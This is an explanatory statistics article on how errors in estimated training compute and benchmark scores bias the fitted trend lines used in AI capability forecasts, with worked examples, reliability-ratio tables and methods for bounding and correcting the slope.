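# Measurement error in AI capability forecasts: how uncertain compute and benchmark figures shift extrapolated trends

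## Which AI forecasts rest on measured inputs

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities are extrapolations. An analyst gathers data on past models, such as the computation used to build each one and its score on a test, fits a line or curve to the data, and extends it to future models. The result is either a predicted level, such as a test score in 2028, or the date when models will reach a given level. Many of the data points are estimates, because most leading AI companies no longer publish how much computation they use and because laboratories run the same test in different ways. Errors in these estimates make the fitted line less certain. In some forecasts they also bias its slope, and collecting more data of the same quality does not remove that bias.

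### Compute, benchmarks and fitted lines

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. When a developer does not publish the number, outsiders can estimate it in two main ways, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. The first is to count operations, which for most language models come to about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. The second is to multiply the chip time used in training by the speed the chips sustained. For example, one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 days of V100 chip time. A V100 does at most 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI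 assumed that it sustained 30% of that, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the chips had sustained 50%, the top of the usual range, the total would have been two-thirds higher.

Compute figures span a wide range. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twelve thousand times the ImageGPT figure. On a linear axis that included Grok-3, ImageGPT would be indistinguishable from zero. Analysts therefore plot the base-10 logarithm, so that 10²² becomes 22 and 10²⁶ becomes 26, and each step of one is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). The log scale also makes errors easier to compare, because an estimate that is three times too high is 0.48 too high on that scale, whatever the model's size.

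The other axis usually shows a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The score is typically the share of tasks the model gets right. Because it cannot go below 0% or above 100%, forecasters often replace the straight line with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends.

A regression fits a line *y* = *a* + *bx* to data, where *x* is a predictor (say, log compute) and *y* is an outcome (say, a score). It chooses the line that minimizes the total of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The slope, *b*, is how much the outcome rises for each one-unit rise in the predictor. A long-range forecast depends heavily on the slope, because the further the analyst extends the line, the more an error in the slope shifts the forecast.

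Here are five invented models.

| Model | True compute (log₁₀ FLOP) | Score (%) | Fitted line (%) | Compute as misrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 21 | 20 | 23 |
| B | 23 | 28 | 30 | 22 |
| C | 24 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| D | 25 | 52 | 50 | 24 |
| E | 26 | 59 | 60 | 27 |

The line through the true compute figures has a slope of exactly 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If extended, it reaches 80% at 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest training runs grow by half an order of magnitude a year, they will reach that level four years after model E.

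Suppose an outside analyst estimates compute and gets four of the five models wrong by a factor of ten, as in the last column. The estimates for A and E are too high, and those for B and D are too low. The errors average to zero and are unrelated to the models' size or performance, yet the refitted line has a slope of 7.1 and doesn't reach 80% until 29.6 on the log scale. Counting from model E's recorded 27, the wait is a little over five years. It would be seven if the analyst learned E's true compute and corrected the starting point but kept the flat line. This is a bad case, since tenfold errors are at the outer limit of Epoch AI's middle confidence grade, but it shows that errors of this kind flatten the fitted line.

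If the same pattern of errors is in the scores instead, ten points too high for A and E and ten too low for B and D, and compute is left unchanged, the slope stays at exactly 10 but the points lie further from the line. In real data the slope will usually move a little, but the result holds on average whenever the errors are unrelated to everything else. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) explains that in a linear regression, error confined to the outcome causes no bias and only adds uncertainty, while error in the predictor causes attenuation, the shrinking of the slope towards zero. The first thing to check about a forecast's data is therefore which axis the noise is on, and then how large it is. Most quantitative AI forecasts use one of four regressions, or a chain of two, and these differ a good deal in which axis is noisy.

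### Loss on compute, inside one laboratory

Developers planning a large training run first train a series of small models and record each one's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Loss tends to fall as a power of compute, and a formula for this relationship is called a scaling law. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the form *L* = (*C*/*C*₀)^−γ, where *L* is loss, *C* is compute, and *C*₀ and γ are fitted to the small models' results. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −γ, which developers extend to the compute of the planned run.

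The experimenters choose the predictor here and can read it off their own records, so its error is small but not zero. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes behind the best-known scaling law differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same architectures. Such errors can bias the slope, but 15% is about 0.07 of an order of magnitude, and the models ranged from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, which is 2.6 orders of magnitude. An error that small relative to the range has little effect on the slope unless it varies systematically with model size.

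The distance of the extrapolation more often limits forecasts of this kind. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with little compute to predict the benchmark results of a model trained with much more, and found the predictions reliable only when the compute of the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's.

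### Benchmark score on estimated compute, across published models

Forecasters outside the laboratories have no controlled experiments, so they must compare models that different companies built in different ways. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison of this kind in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For about 7,000 versions of language models, they plotted scores on six benchmarks against the log of estimated compute, then fitted a sigmoid to the score that only 2% of models at a given compute exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, their curve gives 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

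The predictor, training compute, is now an estimate. The estimate can be decent for models with public weights, because anyone can check the parameter count and the developer has often disclosed the number of training tokens. For closed models, it may rest on guesses about how many chips were used and for how many months. Error in the predictor biases the slope. A large sample helps less than one might think, because many of the 7,000 versions are adaptations of the same base model and share its compute figure, so one wrong estimate affects all of them.

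When Epoch AI has little else to go on, it infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and it tells users to leave those figures out of any analysis of benchmarks against compute. Including them would cause a worse problem than noise, because the regression would partly reproduce the relationship between scores and compute that was assumed in making the estimates.

Comparisons across developers can mislead even when compute and benchmark scores are measured without error. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which compares its own controlled training runs with published models on one compute axis, notes that a steep trend between two published models may partly reflect a poor small model, and not only a training method that scales well.

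### Capability on release date

Many forecasters leave compute out and plot capability against time. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the index estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together. The fit is a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches 168 when extended to mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from about 164.5 to 174.

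The predictor is the model's release date, which the developer announces and anyone can look up. The index scores are uncertain by several points (Claude Fable 5 has a central value of 162.5 and a 90% interval from 159 to 166). Because the score is the outcome variable, this uncertainty makes the fitted trend less certain but doesn't change its expected slope, provided the errors don't drift with time. If benchmarks came to overstate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, the line would be too steep, and the scatter around it wouldn't reveal the error.

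The other widely used trend, from the model evaluation organisation METR, concerns the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI agent has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. METR regresses the log of the horizon on release date, and *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts the resulting doubling time at about four months. Individual horizon estimates are very imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

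Only part of the error in the horizons is outcome error, which would not bias the slope. Each horizon comes from an earlier regression that relates a model's success on a task to how long the task takes a human. Those task lengths are the predictor in that regression, and they come from a few timed attempts or from someone's judgement. Any bias they cause there passes into the horizons and then into the trend.

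A regression on dates also can't show how a slowdown in spending would affect progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) therefore included compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they estimated that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. They derived their compute series for OpenAI from dollar figures, and they acknowledge that converting these to FLOP required guesswork about chips, utilisation and prices.

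Measurement error need not distort the slope here as it does in the cross-company regressions. The calculation divides the past yearly growth of the time horizon by the past yearly growth of compute, and both growth rates are slopes on calendar time. Random errors in single years are therefore errors in the outcome variable. But an error that grows over the years, such as overstating the utilization of recent chips, biases the ratio and therefore the forecast date.

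### One benchmark on another, or on an index

Forecasters sometimes predict a quantity that is hard to measure from one that is easier to measure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a capability score, then regressed the log of METR's time horizon on that score. The score explained 85% of the variation in log horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75% on its own, and the median for a single benchmark was 62% across the 18 with enough data.

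The predictor here is a capability score estimated by a statistical model. Some of the results used to estimate it come from outside sources that did not test every model in the same way. Error in the score biases the slope, which is in the exponent of the fitted relation, horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58). If capability rises 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, three years of progress multiply the time horizon by about 440. If the slope were a tenth lower, the multiple would be about 240.

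Measurement error in capability scores can plausibly shift an estimate by a tenth. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses benchmark capability as a predictor in an economic model. Measuring capability with fewer test items lowered its coefficient by 10% or 30%, depending on which items remained, and a correction using a second measure with independent errors raised it by 8%. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, compares three ways of handling such error. Some economists therefore already treat capability scores as noisy predictors when they study prices and markets.

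Forecasters also chain regressions together. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and then used the rating to predict its benchmark score. Errors in the rating only add scatter in the first step, where the rating is the outcome, but the same errors carry into the second step, where it is the predictor. In tests on past data, the chain still did better than predicting scores directly from compute, with a typical miss of 9.5 percentage points against 11.9. For their forecasts of AI agents, the researchers dropped compute altogether because the figures were no longer public for most leading models.

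### How far can the forecast move?

If the inputs are wrong by a known or bounded amount, a forecast from a regression on release dates may not move much, though its interval should be wider. A forecast from a regression on estimated compute could move by years, in a direction that depends on the kind of error in the estimates.

Nobody appears to have published a full errors-in-variables bounds analysis of a compute-based timeline, which would vary the error in the compute figures over a stated range and report the resulting range of dates. In the closest work, METR (2026) estimated how much noise in task lengths inflates the time horizons of the strongest models it tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the model sizes behind the Chinchilla scaling law (the 2022 result mentioned above) to see when its conclusions would no longer hold. Neither study calculated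 how the errors would change a forecast date.

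## How error in a predictor biases a fitted trend

For the five invented models, errors that averaged to zero cut the fitted slope from 10 points per order of magnitude to 7.1. A short formula predicts that drop from the spread of the models' true compute and the size of the errors. With small changes, the formula also covers regressions with a second predictor and S-shaped curves.

### Attenuation

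Let *x* be a model's true log compute and *y* its score, and suppose *y* = *a* + β*x* + ε, where β is the true slope and ε is everything else that affects the score. The analyst sees only *w* = *x* + *u*, where *u* is the error. Assume for now that *u* is what statisticians call classical error, meaning that it averages zero and is unrelated to both *x* and ε.

Least squares sets the slope equal to the covariance of predictor and outcome (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of the predictor. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in course notes on measurement error, work out what happens to each part when *w* replaces *x*:

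1. The covariance of *w* and *y* is β var(*x*), the same as without error, because *u* is unrelated to everything in *y*.
2. The variance of *w* is var(*x*) + var(*u*), which is larger than without error.
3. As the sample grows, the fitted slope therefore tends to *b* = λβ, where λ = var(*x*) / (var(*x*) + var(*u*)).

Noise in the compute figures spreads the points horizontally but not vertically, which flattens the fitted line. The factor λ is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in recorded compute that comes from true differences between models. For the five invented models, the true compute figures have a variance of 2 and the errors a variance of 0.8, so λ is 2/2.8, or 0.71, and a true slope of 10 becomes a fitted slope of 7.1.

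Error in the score becomes part of the error term ε, so it leaves the slope unbiased. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, uses the name "Iron Law of Econometrics" for the effect of error in the predictor, which usually makes estimates smaller than expected. He cites a review of research on how much schooling raises earnings, where the downward bias is often 25% to 33%.

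Adding more models to the dataset brings *b* closer to λβ rather than the true slope β. In *Reflection on modern methods*, van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) list the belief that a large dataset compensates for measurement error as the first of five myths. A larger sample can restore lost precision, but with unreliable measurements that may take fifty times the data or more. They also point out that attenuation holds only on average, so chance can push the slope above its true value in any one small sample.

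The usual confidence interval doesn't reveal the bias either, because it is centred on the biased slope *b*. *Measurement Error Models in Astronomy* (2011) shows that error in the predictor also leads analysts to underestimate the slope's uncertainty, so the interval can be too narrow.

### Why recent frontier samples suffer most

An error of 0.3 OOM is about a factor of two. How much it flattens the fitted slope depends on how widely true compute varies across the models in the regression. In a dataset that runs from small academic models to the largest commercial ones, true log compute might have a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. Then λ = 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.09) = 0.96, and the slope shrinks by 4%. Among recent frontier models, the standard deviation might be 0.4 OOM. The same error then gives λ = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64, and the slope shrinks by 36%.

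| Spread of true compute (standard deviation, OOM) | λ with error of 0.15 OOM | λ with error of 0.3 OOM | λ with error of 0.5 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

These error sizes are illustrative; the section on the accuracy of compute figures covers the real ones. The analyst sees only the recorded spread, which is wider than the true one, but can use it to calculate λ, which also equals 1 − var(*u*)/var(*w*). In the frontier sample, the recorded standard deviation would be 0.5 OOM, so λ is again 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

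Forecasters have good reasons to prefer recent frontier models, which resemble the next ones more closely than a 2018 model does. But fitting a trend to recent models lowers λ, and their compute data is often worse.

An analyst therefore cannot borrow λ from another dataset, even one that uses the same measuring method. Carroll and Ruppert give an example from nutrition. Two American studies, one of Boston-area nurses and one of a national sample, used the same questionnaire to measure dietary fat. The variance of the differences between paired measurements, which reflects only the error, was almost the same, at 47 and 45. The variance of their sums, which also reflects real differences between people, was 152 among the nurses and 296 in the national sample. If the paired errors were independent and equally large, the reliability ratios were about 0.53 and 0.74. The analyst can sometimes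 reuse the error variance from another dataset, but must use it to compute λ afresh for each sample.

A different factor applies when the predictor is a capability index. A latent trait such as ability has no natural unit, so analysts often rescale the estimated scores to a standard deviation of 1. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, show that this rescaling undoes part of the attenuation. The true slope is then multiplied by the square root of λ, which reduces it to 0.8 of its value when λ is 0.64. The exact factor for a given index depends on how its makers set the scale.

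### The error grows with distance

Errors that average zero don't shift the centre of the data, so the flattened line is still correct at the sample mean, μ. It is too high below the mean and too low above it. At a true compute of *x*₀, the shortfall is (1 − λ) β (*x*₀ − μ).

With a true slope of 10 points per OOM and λ = 0.64, the fitted line is 3.6 points too low at one OOM above the mean and 10.8 points too low at three. With λ = 0.96, it is only 1.2 points too low at three OOMs. Future models nearly always use more compute than the mean, so classical error in compute, taken alone, makes their predicted scores too low for a given amount of compute.

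The fitted line puts the compute needed for a given score 1/λ times as far from the mean, in orders of magnitude (OOM), as the true line does. For the invented models, the true line reached 80% at 10²⁸ FLOP, 4 OOM above their mean of 10²⁴. With λ = 0.714, that distance grows to 4/0.714 = 5.6 OOM, so the flattened line reached 80% at 10²⁹·⁶ FLOP. Any forecast date based on the line shifts by an amount that also depends on how fast compute grows.

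### When the flat line is the right one

The flat line is appropriate when the forecaster enters a compute estimate made in the same way as those used to fit it. Suppose outsiders estimate a new model's compute by the method used for the rest of the frontier sample, and their estimate is one OOM above the mean. Part of that difference is likely to be real and part an overestimate. If true compute and errors are normally distributed, models with that estimate have a true compute only 0.64 OOM above the mean, on average. The true line rises 10 points per OOM, so the model should score 6.4 points above the mean, which is what the flat line predicts without correction. An analyst who corrected the slope to 10 and then entered the same estimate would predict a score 10 points above the mean, which is too high.

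Kukush and Senko (2020), in *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models*, prove the general result that, for lines and polynomials, ordinary least squares gives the best prediction as long as the new case has errors of the same size and structure as the data used for the fit. Under that condition, they call better estimates of the true slope "useless" for prediction.

Long-range AI forecasts rarely meet that condition. A forecaster who asks how well a 10²⁸ FLOP model will do, or who assumes that compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, is using a true value of compute. The flatter fitted line corrects for overestimated compute, and a hypothetical figure needs no such correction, so the right slope is β. The same slope is right for a developer that knows its own planned compute exactly but fits its trend to outsiders' estimates of its competitors' compute.

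The future model comes from a different population than the frontier sample, even if outsiders will have to estimate its compute too. An unusually high compute estimate in the frontier sample should be discounted towards that sample's mean. An estimate of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2029 may be ordinary for that year, so any discount should be towards the 2029 mean, but the old trend line discounts it towards the mean of the old sample.

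The way a sample is narrowed also affects the fitted slope. Keeping only models whose *recorded* compute is above some threshold doesn't change the average score at any recorded value above it, so with normal distributions the slope stays at the full dataset's λβ. Keeping only recent models, or only one developer's, narrows the range of *true* values, which lowers λ and therefore the slope.

### Adding release date as a second predictor

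Later models tend to score better at the same compute because training methods and data improve. To separate this improvement from the effect of compute, analysts regress scores on both log compute and release date, and interpret the date coefficient as the rate of algorithmic progress. Release dates have almost no error, but including them increases the bias caused by error in compute.

The reason is that compute and date rise together. Once the regression has accounted for date, only the part of compute that date doesn't explain is left to identify the compute effect, and all of the error is in that part. Take the recorded variance of compute as 1, of which λ is real and 1 − λ is error. Let *R*² be the share of recorded variance that date explains. Since the error is unrelated to date, all of *R*² comes out of the real part. What remains is 1 − *R*², of which λ − *R*² is real. The partial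 reliability is therefore

λ₁ = (λ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²).

In the wide dataset, λ was 0.96. If date explains 80% of the variance in recorded compute, the partial reliability λ₁ is about 0.81, so attenuation rises from 4% to 19%. If date explains 90%, λ₁ is 0.62. In the frontier sample, λ was 0.64, and λ₁ falls to 0.28 even if date explains only 50% of the variance.

Such low values occur in practice. Carroll and Ruppert describe a regression of breast cancer on saturated fat intake and eight other variables. The variance in measured intake that the other variables left unexplained was 0.217, of which an estimated 0.171 was error. That makes λ₁ about 0.21, so the fitted coefficient missed nearly four-fifths of the effect.

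The date coefficient absorbs the missing compute effect. If true compute grows by *g* OOM a year in the sample, Carroll and Ruppert's formula implies that the date coefficient is too high by (1 − λ₁) β*g*. Jerzak and Jessee note that, with any set of predictors, error in one typically biases the coefficients of all the others unless they are uncorrelated with it.

Suppose that scores truly rise by 10 points per OOM of compute and by 3 points a year from better methods, and that compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year. With λ₁ = 0.81, the regression estimates are about 8.1 points per OOM and 4 points a year, so algorithmic progress looks about a third faster than it is.

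The error does not affect the forecast as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate. The true total is 10 × 0.5 + 3 = 8 points a year, and the fitted total is 8.1 × 0.5 + 4, which is also about 8. The forecast becomes wrong if compute growth changes, and analysts include compute in the model to predict the effect of such changes. If compute growth stops, true progress falls to 3 points a year while the regression still predicts 4. If it doubles, the regression underestimates the gain.

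Significance tests don't detect the problem. Carroll and Ruppert note that the ordinary test of whether the noisy predictor has any effect is still valid, but the test for the error-free predictor typically isn't. With enough AI models in the sample, an analyst could find statistically significant algorithmic progress where there was none.

A second predictor that marks a group, such as open or closed weights, shows the same kind of spurious effect. If closed models have on average one OOM more compute than open ones, and λ₁ is 0.81, the regression estimates an advantage of about 1.9 points for closed models at equal compute, even if their developers have no advantage.

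### Classical, Berkson and differential error

The errors so far have all been classical, meaning that the true value is fixed and estimates scatter around it. An analyst makes this kind of error when estimating training compute by counting a company's chips from press reports and guessing how many weeks the training run lasted. A second analyst would get a different estimate.

In Berkson error, the analyst assigns a value *w* by rule and the true value *x* scatters around it, rather than the reverse, so that *x* = *w* + *v*, with *v* unrelated to *w*. It occurs in epidemiological studies that assign every worker in a job the same value for exposure to a chemical or to radiation. *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* describes the job exposure matrices that supply these values.

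In compute estimates, Berkson error arises when the analyst knows the chip time but assumes a standard utilisation, as Epoch AI did with its 30% for ImageGPT. Some developers will have achieved 20% and others 45%, so their true compute *x* scatters around the recorded figure *w* by an error *v*. Substituting *w* + *v* for *x* gives *y* = *a* + β*w* + (β*v* + ε). The error adds to the scatter around the line, but the slope is still β on average because *v* is unrelated to *w*. If 30% is off by the same factor for every developer, the line shifts sideways but keeps its slope.

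That holds only if utilisation does not vary with run size. If larger runs achieve lower utilisation, so that true compute rises by only 0.9 OOM for each recorded OOM, the fitted slope will be 0.9β.

A single estimate can contain both kinds of error, as when a guessed number of chips is multiplied by a standard utilisation. Carroll and Ruppert acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. If repeating the measurement could give a different answer, at least part of the error is classical.

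Error is differential when it is related to the outcome even among models with the same true compute. Imagine an analyst who is unsure how much compute went into a closed model, sees that it scores surprisingly well, and raises the estimate. The error *u* now rises with ε, and the fitted slope becomes

*b* = λβ + cov(*u*, ε) / var(*w*).

If ε has a standard deviation of 5 points in the frontier sample and a correlation of 0.6 with the compute error, the extra term is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 points per OOM. Adding this to the attenuated slope of 6.4 gives 10, which matches the true slope only by coincidence. A weaker correlation would make the fitted line too flat, and a stronger one would make it too steep.

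Errors in estimated compute can be related to benchmark scores even if the analyst estimates compute before seeing any scores. Van Smeden and colleagues give the example of people with a strong family history of a disease, who recall that history more accurately and are also more likely to fall ill later. Something similar could happen when an analyst applies a standard utilisation figure to every model. If the best engineering teams achieve high utilisation and also have better training methods, the standard figure understates compute for the models that score highest for their compute. The covariance between the compute error and the score residual is then negative, and the fitted slope falls below the true slope β, even though the error looked like harmless Berkson error.

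Taking both variables from one source is another risk. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists this among the exceptions to the rule that error biases results towards zero, and gives the example of people who report their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire. The equivalent in AI forecasting would be a developer's launch announcement that presents both the compute and the score too favourably.

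Of the three kinds of error, I think differential error is the wrong one to rule out by assumption, because the models with the least documented compute also have widely known scores. Carroll and Ruppert warn that researchers cannot tell from the data whether error is differential unless true values are available for a subsample. Most of the bounds and simulation methods in the next section assume that error is not differential.

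### S-shaped curves

The probit curve is the S-curve with the simplest algebra. Its expected score is Φ(*a* + β*x*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the score is 50% when *a* + β*x* is 0 and 84% when it is 1. We assume classical error, with both true compute and the error normally distributed.

Models with the same recorded compute *w* then have different true values, normally distributed around μ + λ(*w* − μ) with variance τ² = λ var(*u*). Their average score is an average over a stretch of the S-curve, and this averaging produces a flatter S-curve. Schafer, Stefanski and Tosteson, in *A Measurement Error Model for Binary and Ordinal Regression*, show that the result is again a probit curve, with every coefficient divided by √(1 + β²τ²).

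Combining the two steps gives a fitted slope of λβ / √(1 + β²τ²), so the curve is flatter than λ alone would make it. Only the discount towards the mean affects the 50% point, because that point is where the expression in brackets equals zero, and dividing the expression by a constant doesn't move its zero. If the true curve reaches 50% at *x*₅₀, the fitted one reaches it at μ + (*x*₅₀ − μ)/λ. The error multiplies the distance between the 50% point and the sample mean by 1/λ, as it does for any level on a straight line.

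Suppose the frontier sample has its mean at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the true curve reaches 50% at 10²⁶ and 84% at 10²⁷. With λ = 0.64, the fitted curve doesn't reach 50% until 10²⁶·⁶ or 80% until 10²⁷·⁹. The true curve reaches 80% at 10²⁶·⁸, so the forecaster overestimates the compute needed for 80% by more than a factor of ten. If the true curve reached 50% at the sample mean, the error would flatten the curve without moving the 50% point.

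The square root often matters little. When Schafer and colleagues applied their correction to a study of nitrogen dioxide and wheezing in children, none of the digits they reported changed, because both the slope and the error were small. The square root matters more for benchmarks that go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved within one or two orders of magnitude.

It also means that Berkson error is no longer harmless. When true values scatter around an assigned value, the assigned value is right on average, so the 50% point doesn't move, but averaging over the scatter still flattens the curve. For a curve with a slope of 3 per OOM, if true compute scatters around the assigned value by 0.15 OOM, the fitted slope is about 9% too low.

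Most AI forecasters use the logistic curve instead of the probit. According to *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014), the two can rarely be told apart by how well they fit, and the logistic version of the shrinkage factor differs only by a constant inside the square root. Carroll and Ruppert report that replacing *x* by its expected value given *w*, the step that produces the factor of 1/λ, works extremely well for logistic regression with a normal predictor. So the result for the 50% point should also hold closely for logistic curves that run from 0% to 100%. It may not hold when the analyst also has to estimate the curve's floor or ceiling, because noise in compute can make a steep curve with a high ceiling look like a shallower curve with a different ceiling.

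## Sensitivity bounds and corrections

Dividing a fitted slope by λ removes the attenuation, but outside analysts rarely know λ for their compute figures. If they assume only that the error is classical, they can calculate a range that contains the true slope. If they also know the size of the error, or have a second estimate of the same models' compute, they can calculate a single corrected slope.

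Suppose a regression of scores on log compute gives a slope *b* of 10 points per OOM and an *R*² of 0.8, so the line explains 80% of the variance in scores. The standard deviation is 1 OOM for recorded compute and 11.2 points for scores.

### Running the regression backwards

Ordinary least squares treats all the scatter around the line as scatter in the scores. An analyst can make the opposite assumption by regressing log compute on the score and inverting the result, so that it again reads in points per OOM. The inverted slope always equals *b*/*R*², which is 12.5 here. If the error is classical, the true slope β lies between 10 and 12.5, for two reasons:

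1. The fitted slope is *b* = λβ, and λ is at most 1, so β is at least *b*.
2. The variance of the scores is β² var(*x*) + var(ε), which is at least β² var(*x*). Their covariance with recorded compute is β var(*x*). Dividing the variance by the covariance gives a ratio of at least β, and that ratio equals *b*/*R*².

The analyst can calculate a range for the corrected forecast without knowing the size of the compute error. Noise in compute scatters the points, so a tight fit means the noise must be small, and λ cannot be lower than *R*². In this example, the error's standard deviation can be at most 0.45 OOM, a factor of 2.8, and a model two OOM above the sample mean should score 20 to 25 points above average.

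Economists often call these the Frisch bounds, after Ragnar Frisch, though Erickson (1993), in *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation*, credits them to a 1921 paper by Corrado Gini. For the five invented models with misrecorded compute, the fitted slope is 7.1 and *R*² is 0.71, so the bounds run from 7.1 to 10.1. They include the true slope of 10, which is near the top because almost all the scatter came from the compute errors.

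The bounds are too wide to be useful when the regression fits poorly, which Erickson says is why researchers rarely use them. In Erickson's example, *R*² is 0.01 and the bounds run from 0.1 to 10. AI regressions often fit much better. When Ho and colleagues regressed log time horizon on capability score, they estimated a slope of 3.69 with an *R*² of 0.85, so the true slope could be as high as 4.34 if the scores contain classical error. Although this range is narrow, three years of capability growth would multiply the time horizon by about 1,290 at the top of it, compared with 440 at the bottom.

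The method also works when the regression includes a second predictor measured without error, such as release date, if the analyst uses the partial *R*². This is the share of the remaining score variance that compute explains once date is accounted for. In the earlier example with both predictors, the regression gave 8.1 points per OOM and 4 points a year, while compute grew by 0.5 OOM a year and scores by 8 points a year. If the partial *R*² is 0.6, the compute slope lies between 8.1 and 13.5. The date coefficient is the yearly score growth that compute growth doesn't account for, 8 − 0.5 × slope, so it lies between about 1.3 and 4 points a year. With a partial *R*² below about 0.5, the range would include zero, and the analyst couldn't tell whether training methods had improved.

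### When several predictors are noisy

With two or more noisy predictors, the bounds can become infinite. Klepper and Leamer (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, extended the method by regressing each variable in turn on the others and solving each equation for the original outcome. If each coefficient has the same sign across all the regressions, the true coefficients lie within the region that the estimates span. Otherwise, no finite bounds exist.

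In a hypothetical regression of scores on log parameters and log training tokens, both predictors are outsiders' estimates. Every variable is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and each predictor has a correlation of 0.8 with the score. The table shows the results for two correlations between the predictors.

| Variable used as the outcome | Coefficients if the predictors correlate at 0.5 (parameters, tokens) | Coefficients if they correlate at 0.9 (parameters, tokens) |
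|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.42, 0.42 |
| Parameters | 0.90, 0.35 | 4.50, −3.25 |
| Tokens | 0.35, 0.90 | −3.25, 4.50 |

At a correlation of 0.5, all the signs agree and each coefficient lies between 0.35 and 0.90, but at 0.9 the signs disagree and the bounds are infinite. When two predictors are this highly correlated, noise could explain all the differences between them, and their true values might be perfectly correlated. The data would then determine only their combined effect, so a combined effect of 1 could be 0.5 from each, or 100 from one and −99 from the other.

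AI datasets are prone to this problem because developers increase parameters, data and compute together. Leamer and Klepper show that limiting the assumed size of the errors can make the bounds finite again. *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Restricted Regressions with Errors in All Variables* (Klepper and Stapleton, 1987) adds that an analyst can also use these limits to test an assumption about the coefficients. If the assumption is wrong, no coefficients will satisfy it once the limits are tight enough.

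### A stated range for reliability

An analyst who can defend a minimum value for λ can bound the slope between *b* and *b*/λ_min. If compute errors in the running example have a standard deviation of at most 0.3 OOM, λ is at least 0.91 and the slope is between 10 and 11 points per OOM. The forecast at two OOM above mean compute is then 20 to 22 points above the average score.

Chalak and Kim (2019), in *Measurement Error in Multiple Equations*, describe other ways to raise the minimum. One is to assume a limit on how well perfectly measured compute could predict scores. Developers differ in their data and training methods, so an analyst might assume that true compute explains at most 90% of the variance in scores. Then λ is at least 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and the slope is at most 11.25.

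Another way to narrow the bounds is to use several outcomes that depend on the same noisy predictor. The minimum for λ is then the *R*² from regressing the predictor on all the outcomes together, which is at least as high as the *R*² from any one of them. In Chalak and Kim's numerical example, three outcomes give minimums of 0.31, 0.34 and 0.27 separately and 0.44 jointly, and the true λ is 0.53. For AI models, the outcomes could be scores on different benchmarks.

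A direct estimate of λ can also be lower than *R*². Suppose the known errors in a compute dataset imply that λ is 0.64, but the regression has an *R*² of 0.8. Apart from sampling error, classical error cannot produce this combination, because the residual variance would have to be negative. Either the errors are smaller than the analyst believed, or they are related to the scores. Comparing λ with *R*² is therefore one of the few ways to detect differential error without knowing any true values.

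The analyst can report a breakdown value, the λ at which a conclusion stops being true, instead of defending a range. Suppose a forecaster concludes that a model two OOM above the mean will score less than 23 points above average. That requires a slope below 11.5, so the conclusion fails if λ is below 10/11.5, or 0.87. At that λ, the error in compute estimates has a standard deviation of 0.36 OOM, or a factor of 2.3. Readers can then judge whether outsiders' estimates are that far off.

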